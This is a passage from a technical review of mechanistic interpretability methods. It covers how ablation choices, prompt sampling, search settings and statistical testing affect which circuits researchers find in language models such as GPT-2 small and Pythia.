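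Ablating the name movers can't change the output of two of the eight backups, 9.0 and 9.7, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and none of the three name movers comes before layer 9. Ablating either backup can have a larger effect once the name movers are ablated only because normalisation or later components respond differently.

The dose account doesn't cover all the remaining backups either. Of the six in layers 10 and 11, all but 10.1 and 10.6 have a measurable slope. Gong and colleagues use 10.6 as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they zeroed the name movers. The two results don't strictly conflict, because Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and measured a direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues varied two and measured a total effect. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out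 a component that responds only under ablation.

Differences in the ablations make the studies harder to compare.

| Study | Ablated | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Heads in the IOI circuit | Mean over prompts with three unrelated names |
| McGrath and colleagues | Whole layers | Outputs on other factual prompts |
| Rushing and Nanda | Single heads | Output on unrelated text |
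| Gong and colleagues | Sets of heads | Zero, with other types as a check |
| Ahmad and colleagues | One or two core neurons or heads | A chosen dose between paired prompts |

Even mean ablation, which removes the signal on average, gives an uneven dose. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for the IOI name movers and found a median close to 0 for both heads. But the dose for head 9.6 fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9.

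If Gong and colleagues are right, a small ablation effect may mean only that another component can compensate for the one removed. Researchers can address this by ablating suspected partners together, but Gong and colleagues' method needs the primary set as a starting point, and a search that discarded the name movers for their small effect would leave them out of that set. Researchers can spot possible compensation by comparing direct and total effects. The name movers contribute 2.52 directly, but ablating them causes a drop of only 0.28.

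On the dose account, the figure of 0.28 is the name movers' contribution minus the opposition that disappears with them. It correctly describes the effect of zeroing those heads but greatly understates what they contribute in the intact model. To separate the two parts, a researcher would need to use matched prompts and several doses, and measure how later components respond at each dose. Ablating more heads would not be enough alone.

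## How the result depends on the analyst's choices

The IOI circuit keeps 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference in the test Wang and colleagues chose. In another reasonable test of the same circuit, the median score is well over 100%. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders drew attention to this problem in 2024 in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. Later studies also varied the prompts and search settings, and often found different circuits for the same task. Researchers disagree about how often these circuits reflect different computations.

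### Six choices in one test

Miller and colleagues break an ablation test into six choices. The table shows how two well-known studies made them.

| Choice | Options | Test of the IOI circuit | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Heads, neurons, learned features and others | Heads | Heads and MLP layers |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes | Edges |
| Replacement | Zero, mean, noise or resampling | Mean | Resampling |
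| Token positions | Separate or all together | Separate | All together |
| Direction | Noising or denoising | Noising | Noising |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement | Complement |

They compared seven published studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

They then retested the IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. The median was well over 100% when the test also kept token positions separate, the version closest to the circuit Wang and colleagues had described. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it was higher when the right name came second in the opening clause.

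Two other circuits were just as sensitive to these choices. With edge ablation, the docstring circuit scored much higher under mean ablation than under resampling. Its score also fell when the test limited each head to the token positions in the published description, which suggests that the heads matter at other positions too. The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced the whole model's activations with averages, its accuracy was about 33%, the level expected by chance. With resampling, the donor athlete always played a different sport, so the model's accuracy fell to 0%, and the circuit also scored 0%. The researchers who found this circuit wanted only to locate where recall happens, so these results don't refute them.

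Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". In the compiled proportion model, for example, the correct circuit changes with the replacement value. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the analyst wants the circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation if the analyst takes that as given.

This argument explains why different replacements give different scores, but it doesn't explain all the differences found. Computing the mean from more prompts can also change the score, even though the analyst is still measuring the same thing about the model. Those differences are measurement error, and readers can't see them when a paper reports only one score.

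A circuit can also score well on one test and poorly on another. Seth and colleagues (2026) used their toolkit, *CircuitKIT*, to find circuits for two tasks in each of six model families. All twelve circuits scored at least 0.91 in a patching test. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on the IOI task.

### Circuits as statistical estimates

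Even with a fixed method, the circuit depends on which prompts the analyst uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) therefore treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. Each edge has a true average effect over all possible prompts. A search estimates that average from a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, and a cutoff on the estimates then determines which edges the circuit includes.

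When every edge of GPT-2 small was patched exactly, one prompt at a time, an edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, which estimates these effects quickly from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

Averaging can give a precise score for an edge even when its effect varies widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 independent prompts has a standard error of about 3% of the mean. But the circuit includes only edges that score above a cutoff, so if many edges score close to it, small errors determine which ones the analyst reports.

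Méloux and colleagues compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 100-edge circuits with 50 edges in common have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. The table gives averages for EAP-IG over three models and up to three tasks.

| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index | Answers that differ from the full model's |
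|---|---|---|
| Resample the same prompts, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| Generate a new set | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewording them did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to rewording, even though the particular edges vary with the sample. The experimental setup could also explain the difference. The researchers did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts, so the resampling and rewording results cover different sets of tasks. A resampled set also leaves out about 37% of the original prompts on average and repeats others, so it contains less information than a new set of the same size.

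Changing the settings had larger effects. Seven combinations of scoring method, averaging method and replacement were tested on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B. On IOI, one circuit had an index of only 0.07 with the most typical circuit, but the two shared one edge and both failed at the task. The IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and each disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The Greater-Than results are better evidence because six of the seven circuits matched about 80% of the model's answers. One of those six was the most typical circuit, and its index with each of the other five was between 0.09 and 0.57.

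Some of the instability comes from the scoring method, so a better method can reduce it. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at each step between the corrupted and clean prompts. CEAP, which Wu and colleagues introduce in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weights each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. Suppose an activation moves from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, while the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, which gives $1\times1=1$. CEAP gives $2\times1+0\times0=2$, which matches the change in the output. Across different samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

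Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat every search on at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8; their own average was 0.56. *CIRCUS* (2026) instead varies the settings, records how often each edge survives, and sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise. These frequencies depend on which settings the analyst includes. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that the circuit will stay the same if the dataset changes by less than a stated amount.

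### When more data would not help

Unlimited prompts would eliminate sampling error, but several circuits might still pass every test equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability. The instability in the previous experiments is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for non-identifiability in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, then tested every subgraph connecting the inputs to the output, with the rest of the network removed. Of these subgraphs, 85 computed XOR perfectly.

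Next they counted the ways to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.3 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only values above 0.7. Either interpretation meets the criterion if the later neurons can be interpreted consistently with it. The 85 circuits averaged 536 valid interpretations each, about 45,500 in all.

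They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate steps. They counted a match only if every interchange intervention had the predicted effect, and still found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, though the reduction levelled off after four gates. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

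These counts partly reflect weak tests. A circuit passed if it gave the right outputs, with no check for completeness. The neuron in the example counts how many inputs are on, so "OR" and "AND" are two rough descriptions of one graded signal. Requiring interpretations to account for the full range of a neuron's output would remove some of the conflicts, but it would still leave more than one of the 85 circuits.

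In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They trained a mask to find a small set of edges that could do IOI with all the other edges set to zero. Then they trained a second mask, with a penalty for reusing edges from the first.

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
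| Accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%, which is about twice the overlap expected from random sets of the same sizes. As the search was repeated to get 20 circuits, the set of edges shared by all the circuits found so far kept shrinking.

The last row of the table shows that removing either circuit leaves the model at about chance, but this doesn't prove that the circuit is complete, meaning that it contains every mechanism capable of doing the task. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, and the full second circuit can do the task perfectly. The model then fails either because the 96 shared edges are essential or because the edges outside both circuits interfere.

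Chen and colleagues believe that both circuits support the task in the normal model, and that neither is merely a backup. Their experiment gives weaker evidence for this than for non-uniqueness, because it shows what each set of edges can do when a trained mask has silenced everything else. As with optimal ablation, training could have found a route that works under those conditions but contributes little in the intact model.

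### A multiverse of IOI circuits

In a multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, researchers repeat a study with every combination of settings that a competent analyst might defend. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applies this method to IOI in GPT-2 small. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale wanted to know whether two analysts would submit compatible descriptions of the same system.

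Mahale registered in advance a plan to try every combination of seven choices, with options taken from published software: the search objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, threshold, prompt variant and random seed. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it mostly used early, middle or late layers.

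Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, because in the others no circuit met the threshold. Mahale discarded 0.3% of the combinations that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing the circuit does, but 63% of those that used KL divergence, 68% for logit difference and 78% for sufficiency. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the final circuits instead of the planned 25%.

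Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, a large circuit in the early layers, accounted for 41.1% of the results. The second most common, a small circuit in the late layers, accounted for 28.5%. The table shows how often statements differed when Mahale compared only combinations that shared one choice or the same circuit size.

| Held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
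|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, and no mention of size in the statement | 27.1% |

No single choice explains most of the disagreement. Circuit size does, but it is a result of the other choices.

The median overlap between two circuits, measured by the Jaccard index, was only 4%, and differences in size explain much of this as well. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. If one circuit is 25 times as large as another, their Jaccard index can't exceed 4%, even if the larger contains every edge of the smaller. By Mahale's counts, about 47% of the pairs differ in size by at least that much. The median is therefore weak evidence about whether circuits of similar size agree.

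The figure of 27.1% is a fairer measure of disagreement about location, but it averages two very different groups. Circuits with 5,000 or more edges all led to the same statement, as did random sets of that size. Among circuits of any one size from 10 to 2,000 edges, statements that included size differed 34–58% of the time. With size held fixed, statements from real circuits differed 27.5% of the time overall, compared with 42.3% for random ones, so the searches had found something about the model.

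Mahale studied one model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M. All the search methods were gradient-based. The grid weights every published option equally, including some that many researchers would now avoid, so 73.2% is not an estimate of how often two careful analysts would disagree in practice.

### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can share few edges and still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. Their main task was copying a target word from a prompt that gives five random words, the target, ten distracting words and then the first five again. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control set that followed natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times on each of these five sets in each of five Pythia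 models, which gave 75 circuits.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from repeated searches on the same word-frequency band differed almost as much as circuits for different bands. The average Jaccard index was 0.37 for different bands, compared with 0.39 for repeated searches on the same band, so most of the variation had nothing to do with word frequency.

The circuits also worked outside their own bands. In Pythia-410M, circuits found on rarer words got 96.5% of answers right on more common words, and circuits found on more common words got 91.7% right on rarer ones. The gap was wider in Pythia-1.4B, at 92.1% and 71.7%. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five sets recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy on their own. When the researchers tested circuits on prompts from another draw of the same band, accuracy stayed within 2%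 of its original level, even where only 21–27% of edges had appeared in all three searches.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect different mechanisms by training small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue word signalled that the model should copy from the prompt, and another that it should answer from a memorised table. Six models passed a separate check that copying relied on attention heads and table lookup on MLP layers. In these models, the average Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models again found different edges but good transfer between bands.

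Some of their other evidence is weaker:

- They report that edges specific to one band help other bands 81–97% as much as their own. But the gain from adding these edges to the common core equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, while elsewhere they report that edges unique to one band add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have included edges that several bands share, which we would expect to transfer.
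- They swapped residual streams between prompts from different bands, and the model gave the donor's answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. These swaps were at the last token and mostly in late layers, where the stream may already hold the answer however the model computed it.
- In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on whether they got a prompt right 78–93% of the time. The circuits' average accuracy was 88–96%. Two circuits with those accuracies and completely unrelated errors would agree about 79–92% of the time.

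Mahale addressed the last problem with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement we would expect by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from the accuracies alone. If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts, $p_e$ is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. If they agree on 91% of prompts, $\kappa$ is $0.09/0.18=0.5$. For the IOI circuits, raw agreement was 60% and kappa was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right. Mahale concludes that these circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

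The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they compared different kinds of circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one method and varied the words, and nearly all their circuits retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and included many circuits that barely did the task. At the size with the lowest accuracy, circuits were right 51% of the time on a choice between two names, which is about chance, so they had no mechanism to share.

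Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, including where accuracy reached 95%, so weak circuits can't fully explain the low values. But when two circuits are nearly always right, kappa depends on their few errors. Both might copy the right name by the same route but fail on different prompts because each is missing different minor parts. Settling the question for IOI would require running the transfer and shared-core tests on Mahale's accurate circuits.

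### Prompt wording

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao found stronger evidence of different mechanisms when they changed the form of the prompt. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, including IOI and addition. Some versions changed the complexity, such as using three people instead of two, and others changed the syntax or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version with EAP-IG, keeping 5% of the edges, and tested it on related versions of the same task in up to three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it did worse than the other version's own circuit by more than the measurement noise.

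Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. One task listed which object was in which box and then asked about a box. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is weaker evidence because the harder version could use everything the easier one uses and more. Edge overlap would not have distinguished these cases well, since the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

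Wu and colleagues found that the circuit also depends on how the prompt is worded. They searched for a separate circuit for each subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between groups. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. This goes further than their evidence, because low overlap alone doesn't show that the computations differ. They also tested the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, hoping that sparsity would force different templates to share one circuit. Overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks.

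If a dataset mixes prompts that the model handles differently, a search can merge the mechanisms without the faithfulness score showing it. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this in Llama 3.1 8B by combining addition with the box task.

| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

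Only 28% of the mixed circuit's edges were in both the addition circuit and the box circuit, even though the mixed circuit looks like a single mechanism that handles both tasks. Another 55% were only in the box circuit, 15% were only in the addition circuit, and 2% were in neither.

To address this, the researchers score every edge on each prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and then search for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs that hadn't transferred, this put at least 87% of the prompts into groups dominated by one version. Four of the seven then gave circuits that clearly covered different versions, compared with two when the prompts were split at random. The researchers set the number of groups themselves. For the other 129 pairs, the results were not consistently clearer than with random groups.

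## Checks against known circuits and against chance

Hand-found circuits are an unreliable standard for judging a search, as Conmy and colleagues admitted. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) checked the best-known one, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, by resampling each of the model's components in turn on 10,000 IOI prompts. Resampling a component inside the published circuit changed the model's answer on 2.8% of prompts on average, compared with 0.9% for one outside it. But some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside. Resampling the first MLP layer, which the 26-head circuit doesn't cover, changed the answer on 99.9% of prompts.

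These figures don't show that particular heads are in the circuit by mistake, because self-repair can hide a head's contribution. But when a search disagrees with a hand-found circuit, either could be wrong. There may be more than one correct circuit, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated its searches and found different edges that served the same function. Researchers have therefore built models whose circuits they know in advance, and compared circuits with what chance would produce.

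### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the compiler that produced two of ACDC's test models. It turns programs written in RASP, a language designed to match what transformers can do, into transformers. Operations that act on each position separately become MLP layers, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads. The compiler arranges these parts into layers in the right order and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

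The proportion model from those tests handles a short input in two steps:

| Input | a | x | b | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer marks each "x" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head averages the marks so far | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two each hold one row of results. The model has another attention layer and another MLP layer, which do nothing.

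There is no dispute about which components this compiled model uses, but ACDC's results on compiled models showed that the correct set of edges still depends on the replacement activations. Compiled models are also unrealistic, because most of their weights are zero, they have no layer normalisation, and their variables never overlap. Lindner and colleagues tried compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, but Gupta and colleagues point out that components that did nothing before compression still do nothing afterwards. A search could succeed on such a model just because everything outside the circuit does nothing.

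### Trained models with a planted circuit

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers that learned their weights by gradient descent but were trained to use a chosen circuit. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit. The researchers first assign each step of the program to a component, then train the model to meet three conditions:

- It gives the right answer.
- Swapping in an assigned component's activation from another input changes the answer just as swapping that step would change the program's answer.
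- Resampling a component with no assigned step leaves the answer unchanged.

The third condition is new. Suppose a program computes $3x+2$ and component A does this correctly, but two unassigned components write $x$ and $-x$. The model meets the first two conditions because the extra terms cancel. But if $x=1$ and we patch the component that writes $x$ with its value for $x=5$, the output rises from 5 to 9, and the third condition penalises the model for this.

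Gupta and colleagues evaluated 16 of these models in detail, and all 16 met the conditions on every validation input. But training had resampled only one unassigned component at a time. When the researchers replaced all of them at once with their means, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%, and no output on the proportion task stayed within the permitted error of 0.05. They suggest that such a large intervention pushes activations outside their usual range. Backup components are another possible cause. To discourage them, the researchers resampled about half of the unassigned components together for most of the later models. The "known" circuits in the 16 main models are therefore reliable mainly when components are resampled one at a time.

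They then ran five search methods on the 16 models and measured the area under the ROC curve. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, with ties counting as half.

| Compared with ACDC | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Learned mask over nodes | 74% | 0.0004 |
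| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Learned mask over edges | 54% | 0.03 |

Gupta and colleagues describe ACDC as significantly better than both kinds of mask, but 54% is only slightly above 50%. EAP may have done poorly partly because of how they made the models. The gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the models made no errors. On the language models in MIB, EAP often did nearly as well as EAP-IG.

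To test how realistic the planted and compiled models were, they trained small transformers on the same tasks in the usual way. On the proportion task, the KL divergence between a model's weight distribution and that of the normally trained model was 0.16 for the planted model and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also ran ACDC at a range of thresholds and measured each model's accuracy without the parts ACDC had rejected. Across five tasks, the planted models' accuracy correlated with that of the normally trained models at 0.80 on average, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models.

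Even the normally trained models were tiny and did only one task each, so no component had to serve several behaviours. Good scores on InterpBench show that a method can find a circuit when there is a clear answer, but not that it will work on a large language model. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench will also fail on larger models, but this is doubtful for EAP if the small gradients are a side effect of the training.

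### Random circuits and reset networks

A chance baseline tests whether a circuit does better than a random one of the same size. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) used EAP-IG to study how four models tell whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the" with a thing. The circuit needed 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B to reach 85% faithfulness, and 7–13% in the other models. Random sets with the same number of edges scored 86–94 percentage points lower, so they recovered essentially nothing.

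This result shows that not every circuit of that size would have worked. The test is easy to pass, though, because randomly chosen edges may not even form a path from input to output. The comparison also favors the published circuit, since it is the best one a search could find and is compared with a single random draw.

Conmy and colleagues tested circuit discovery methods on a network that could not do the task. They took a two-layer model that can continue repeated sequences and shuffled the weights within each layer. The resulting "reset" network can no longer do this, but its activations are about the same size as before. Each method then searched the reset network for a subgraph whose output matched the original model's. Since the reset network has no mechanism for the task, a trustworthy method should fail to find such a subgraph.

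ACDC, the trained mask and the gradient ranking all came much closer to the original output when they searched the trained network than when they searched the reset one. But with zero ablation, the mask and the gradient ranking also made progress on the reset network, and the mask made some progress with corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues concluded that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. This was already a concern because in 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues had found subnetworks that classified images well inside networks with random weights. A search with enough subgraphs to choose from can find one with a behaviour that the whole network doesn't have.

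A reset network can show that a method finds circuits that don't exist, but it can't confirm any particular circuit in the trained model. ACDC's better result also comes from a graph of only 305 edges, and GPT-2 small has vastly more possible subgraphs.

### Significance tests for published circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues turned the usual criteria for judging a whole circuit into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that is rejected only if the data would be very unlikely under it. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models.

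The **equivalence** test checks whether the circuit preserves the behaviour. It counts the prompts on which the circuit scores higher than the full model. The null hypothesis is that this happens on 40–60% of prompts, as expected if the differences between the two are random.

The **independence** test checks whether the behaviour is located in the circuit. Its null hypothesis is that ablating the circuit leaves a model whose score on a prompt is unrelated to the full model's score. The researchers measured how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, then repeated the measurement many times with one set shuffled. The circuit fails if the real dependence is stronger than in nearly all the shuffles.

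**Minimality** tests for unnecessary edges. The researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times to learn how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. The null hypothesis for each edge in the circuit is that removing it changes the score more than removing at least 90% of these irrelevant edges would. The circuit fails if this hypothesis is rejected for any edge after correcting for multiple tests.

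| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Same scores as the model | Pass | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fail | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

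Shi and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the docstring circuit is minimal. Their main table lists it as minimal, but they report in an appendix that fewer than half of its edges matter more than irrelevant edges. The other two circuits are more clearly not minimal, since they could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness.

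The equivalence test doesn't measure how far a circuit's scores are from the model's, so a circuit can fail it and still approximate the model well. For example, a circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails, while one that scores 3 above it on half the prompts and 3 below it on the rest passes.

Passing is also weak evidence, because a circuit passes whenever the data can't reject the null hypothesis, and a small sample can rarely reject it. In the independence test, the measured dependence was 0.001 for induction, IOI and docstrings, but only induction passed, and its data had only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports this for its test of whether circuits work best on the word frequencies used to find them. The test had an 80% chance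 of detecting an accuracy advantage of 0.013–0.026, depending on the model, so its negative result rules out all but small advantages.

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones made of complete paths from input to output. To pass, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of them, which is strong evidence that it beats more than 90% of all such random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits had 90% of the model's edges. Random circuits of that size can easily miss edges that a task needs. If a task needs 20 particular edges, a random 90% of the edges will include all 20 only about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}\approx0.12$).

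In the reverse test, Shi and colleagues asked whether ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random one of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit. But for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the circuit with paired prompts did more damage than ablating the entire model. Ablating the entire model this way gives its normal output on the other prompt, while ablating only the circuit mixes activations from the two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. They conclude that the damage from ablating a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

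### Checking results while the data come in

Ordinary significance tests assume that the researcher chose the sample size in advance. In practice, people often stop once the results seem convincing. If someone checks for significance at the 5% level ten times, at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts a solution from statistics. The researcher first specifies the prompts, the interventions and a score between 0 and 1. After each test, the method gives a range for the average score. There is at least a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true average, however long the experiment runs, so the researcher can stop at any time.

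The simplest version divides the 5% risk of error among all possible stopping points. After $n$ tests, the range extends this far on either side of the measured average:

$$b_n=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}},\qquad \delta_n=\frac{6\times0.05}{\pi^2n^2}$$

The values of $\delta_n$ add up to 0.05 over all $n$. After 2,000 tests, $b_n$ is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the equivalent range with a fixed sample size.

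In a better version, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against a proposed average $m$. Each score $B$ multiplies the money by $1+\lambda(B-m)$, where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. If $m$ is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. We can therefore reject $m$ once the money reaches 20 units. For example, if every score is 0.97, $m$ is 0.90 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, each test multiplies the money by 1.035, and it passes 20 units after 88 tests. This version works especially well when the scores vary little.

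Asiaee applied both versions to IOI in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of the logit difference restored by denoising a circuit. For a 13-head circuit, the betting version needed 102 tests to establish that the average score was at least 0.90, while the simpler version needed 1,875. After 2,000 tests, the betting version's range was about 0.005 on either side.

However, a circuit of just three name movers averaged 0.964, against 0.972 for the 13 heads. Denoising only the last step of a mechanism can restore the answer, and measuring the score more precisely would not change that. The score also counts anything above 1 as 1, so it doesn't show when a circuit overshoots the model.

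The guarantee covers only the interventions specified at the start. In a separate experiment on an image classifier, a simplified network agreed with the original on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Researchers can test likely failures more often without biasing the average if they give those tests less weight. Asiaee warns that the ranges are too optimistic if someone tests many components and reports only the best one.

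### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

Suppose none of the heads in a model affects a task. Because of chance differences between prompts, each head's measured effect is equally likely to be 0.5 or −0.5. A researcher keeps the head with the largest measured effect.

| Heads compared | Average effect of the chosen head on the same prompts | On new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
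| 3 | 0.375 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.499 | 0 |

The chosen head looks important only because the researcher picked it for a score that was high by chance on those prompts. Choosing heads this way also inflates real effects. If all ten heads had a true effect of 1, the chosen head would appear to have an effect of about 1.5.

Testing all 144 heads in GPT-2 small can make a head with no effect look important. Suppose every head's true effect is zero, and its measured effect varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the other heads. Over 100 prompts, the largest average effect among the heads will typically be about 0.26, and there is a 97% chance that at least one head's ordinary 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero.

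One remedy is to divide the 5% risk among the 144 heads, which widens each interval from ±0.20 to ±0.36. Another is to repeat the whole selection on data with no effect. The researcher could reverse the sign of every head's effect on a random half of the prompts, pick the best head again, and do this 1,000 times. In this example the best heads would average about 0.26, so the original result would be unremarkable. The reset-network experiment similarly repeats the full search where there is nothing to find. Comparing a circuit with random ones doesn't account for selection, because nobody selected the random circuits for their scores.

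The most direct remedy is to test the chosen component on new prompts. Punzo and colleagues used 500 prompt pairs to find each circuit and kept the rest for testing. This rules out luck with the search prompts, but not problems that both sets share. They had already discarded every pair on which the model failed, at least half of the total, so neither set shows how the circuit behaves when the model is wrong.

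In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C, and looked for heads that made its preference between two answer words depend on how many of each letter the string contained. For three of the four letter orders, their separate test batches added little because each order allowed only one prompt per count, which the batches repeated. Testing new counts was more informative. Ablating the chosen heads removed 61–84% of the effect at the new counts, compared with 66–92% at the original ones.

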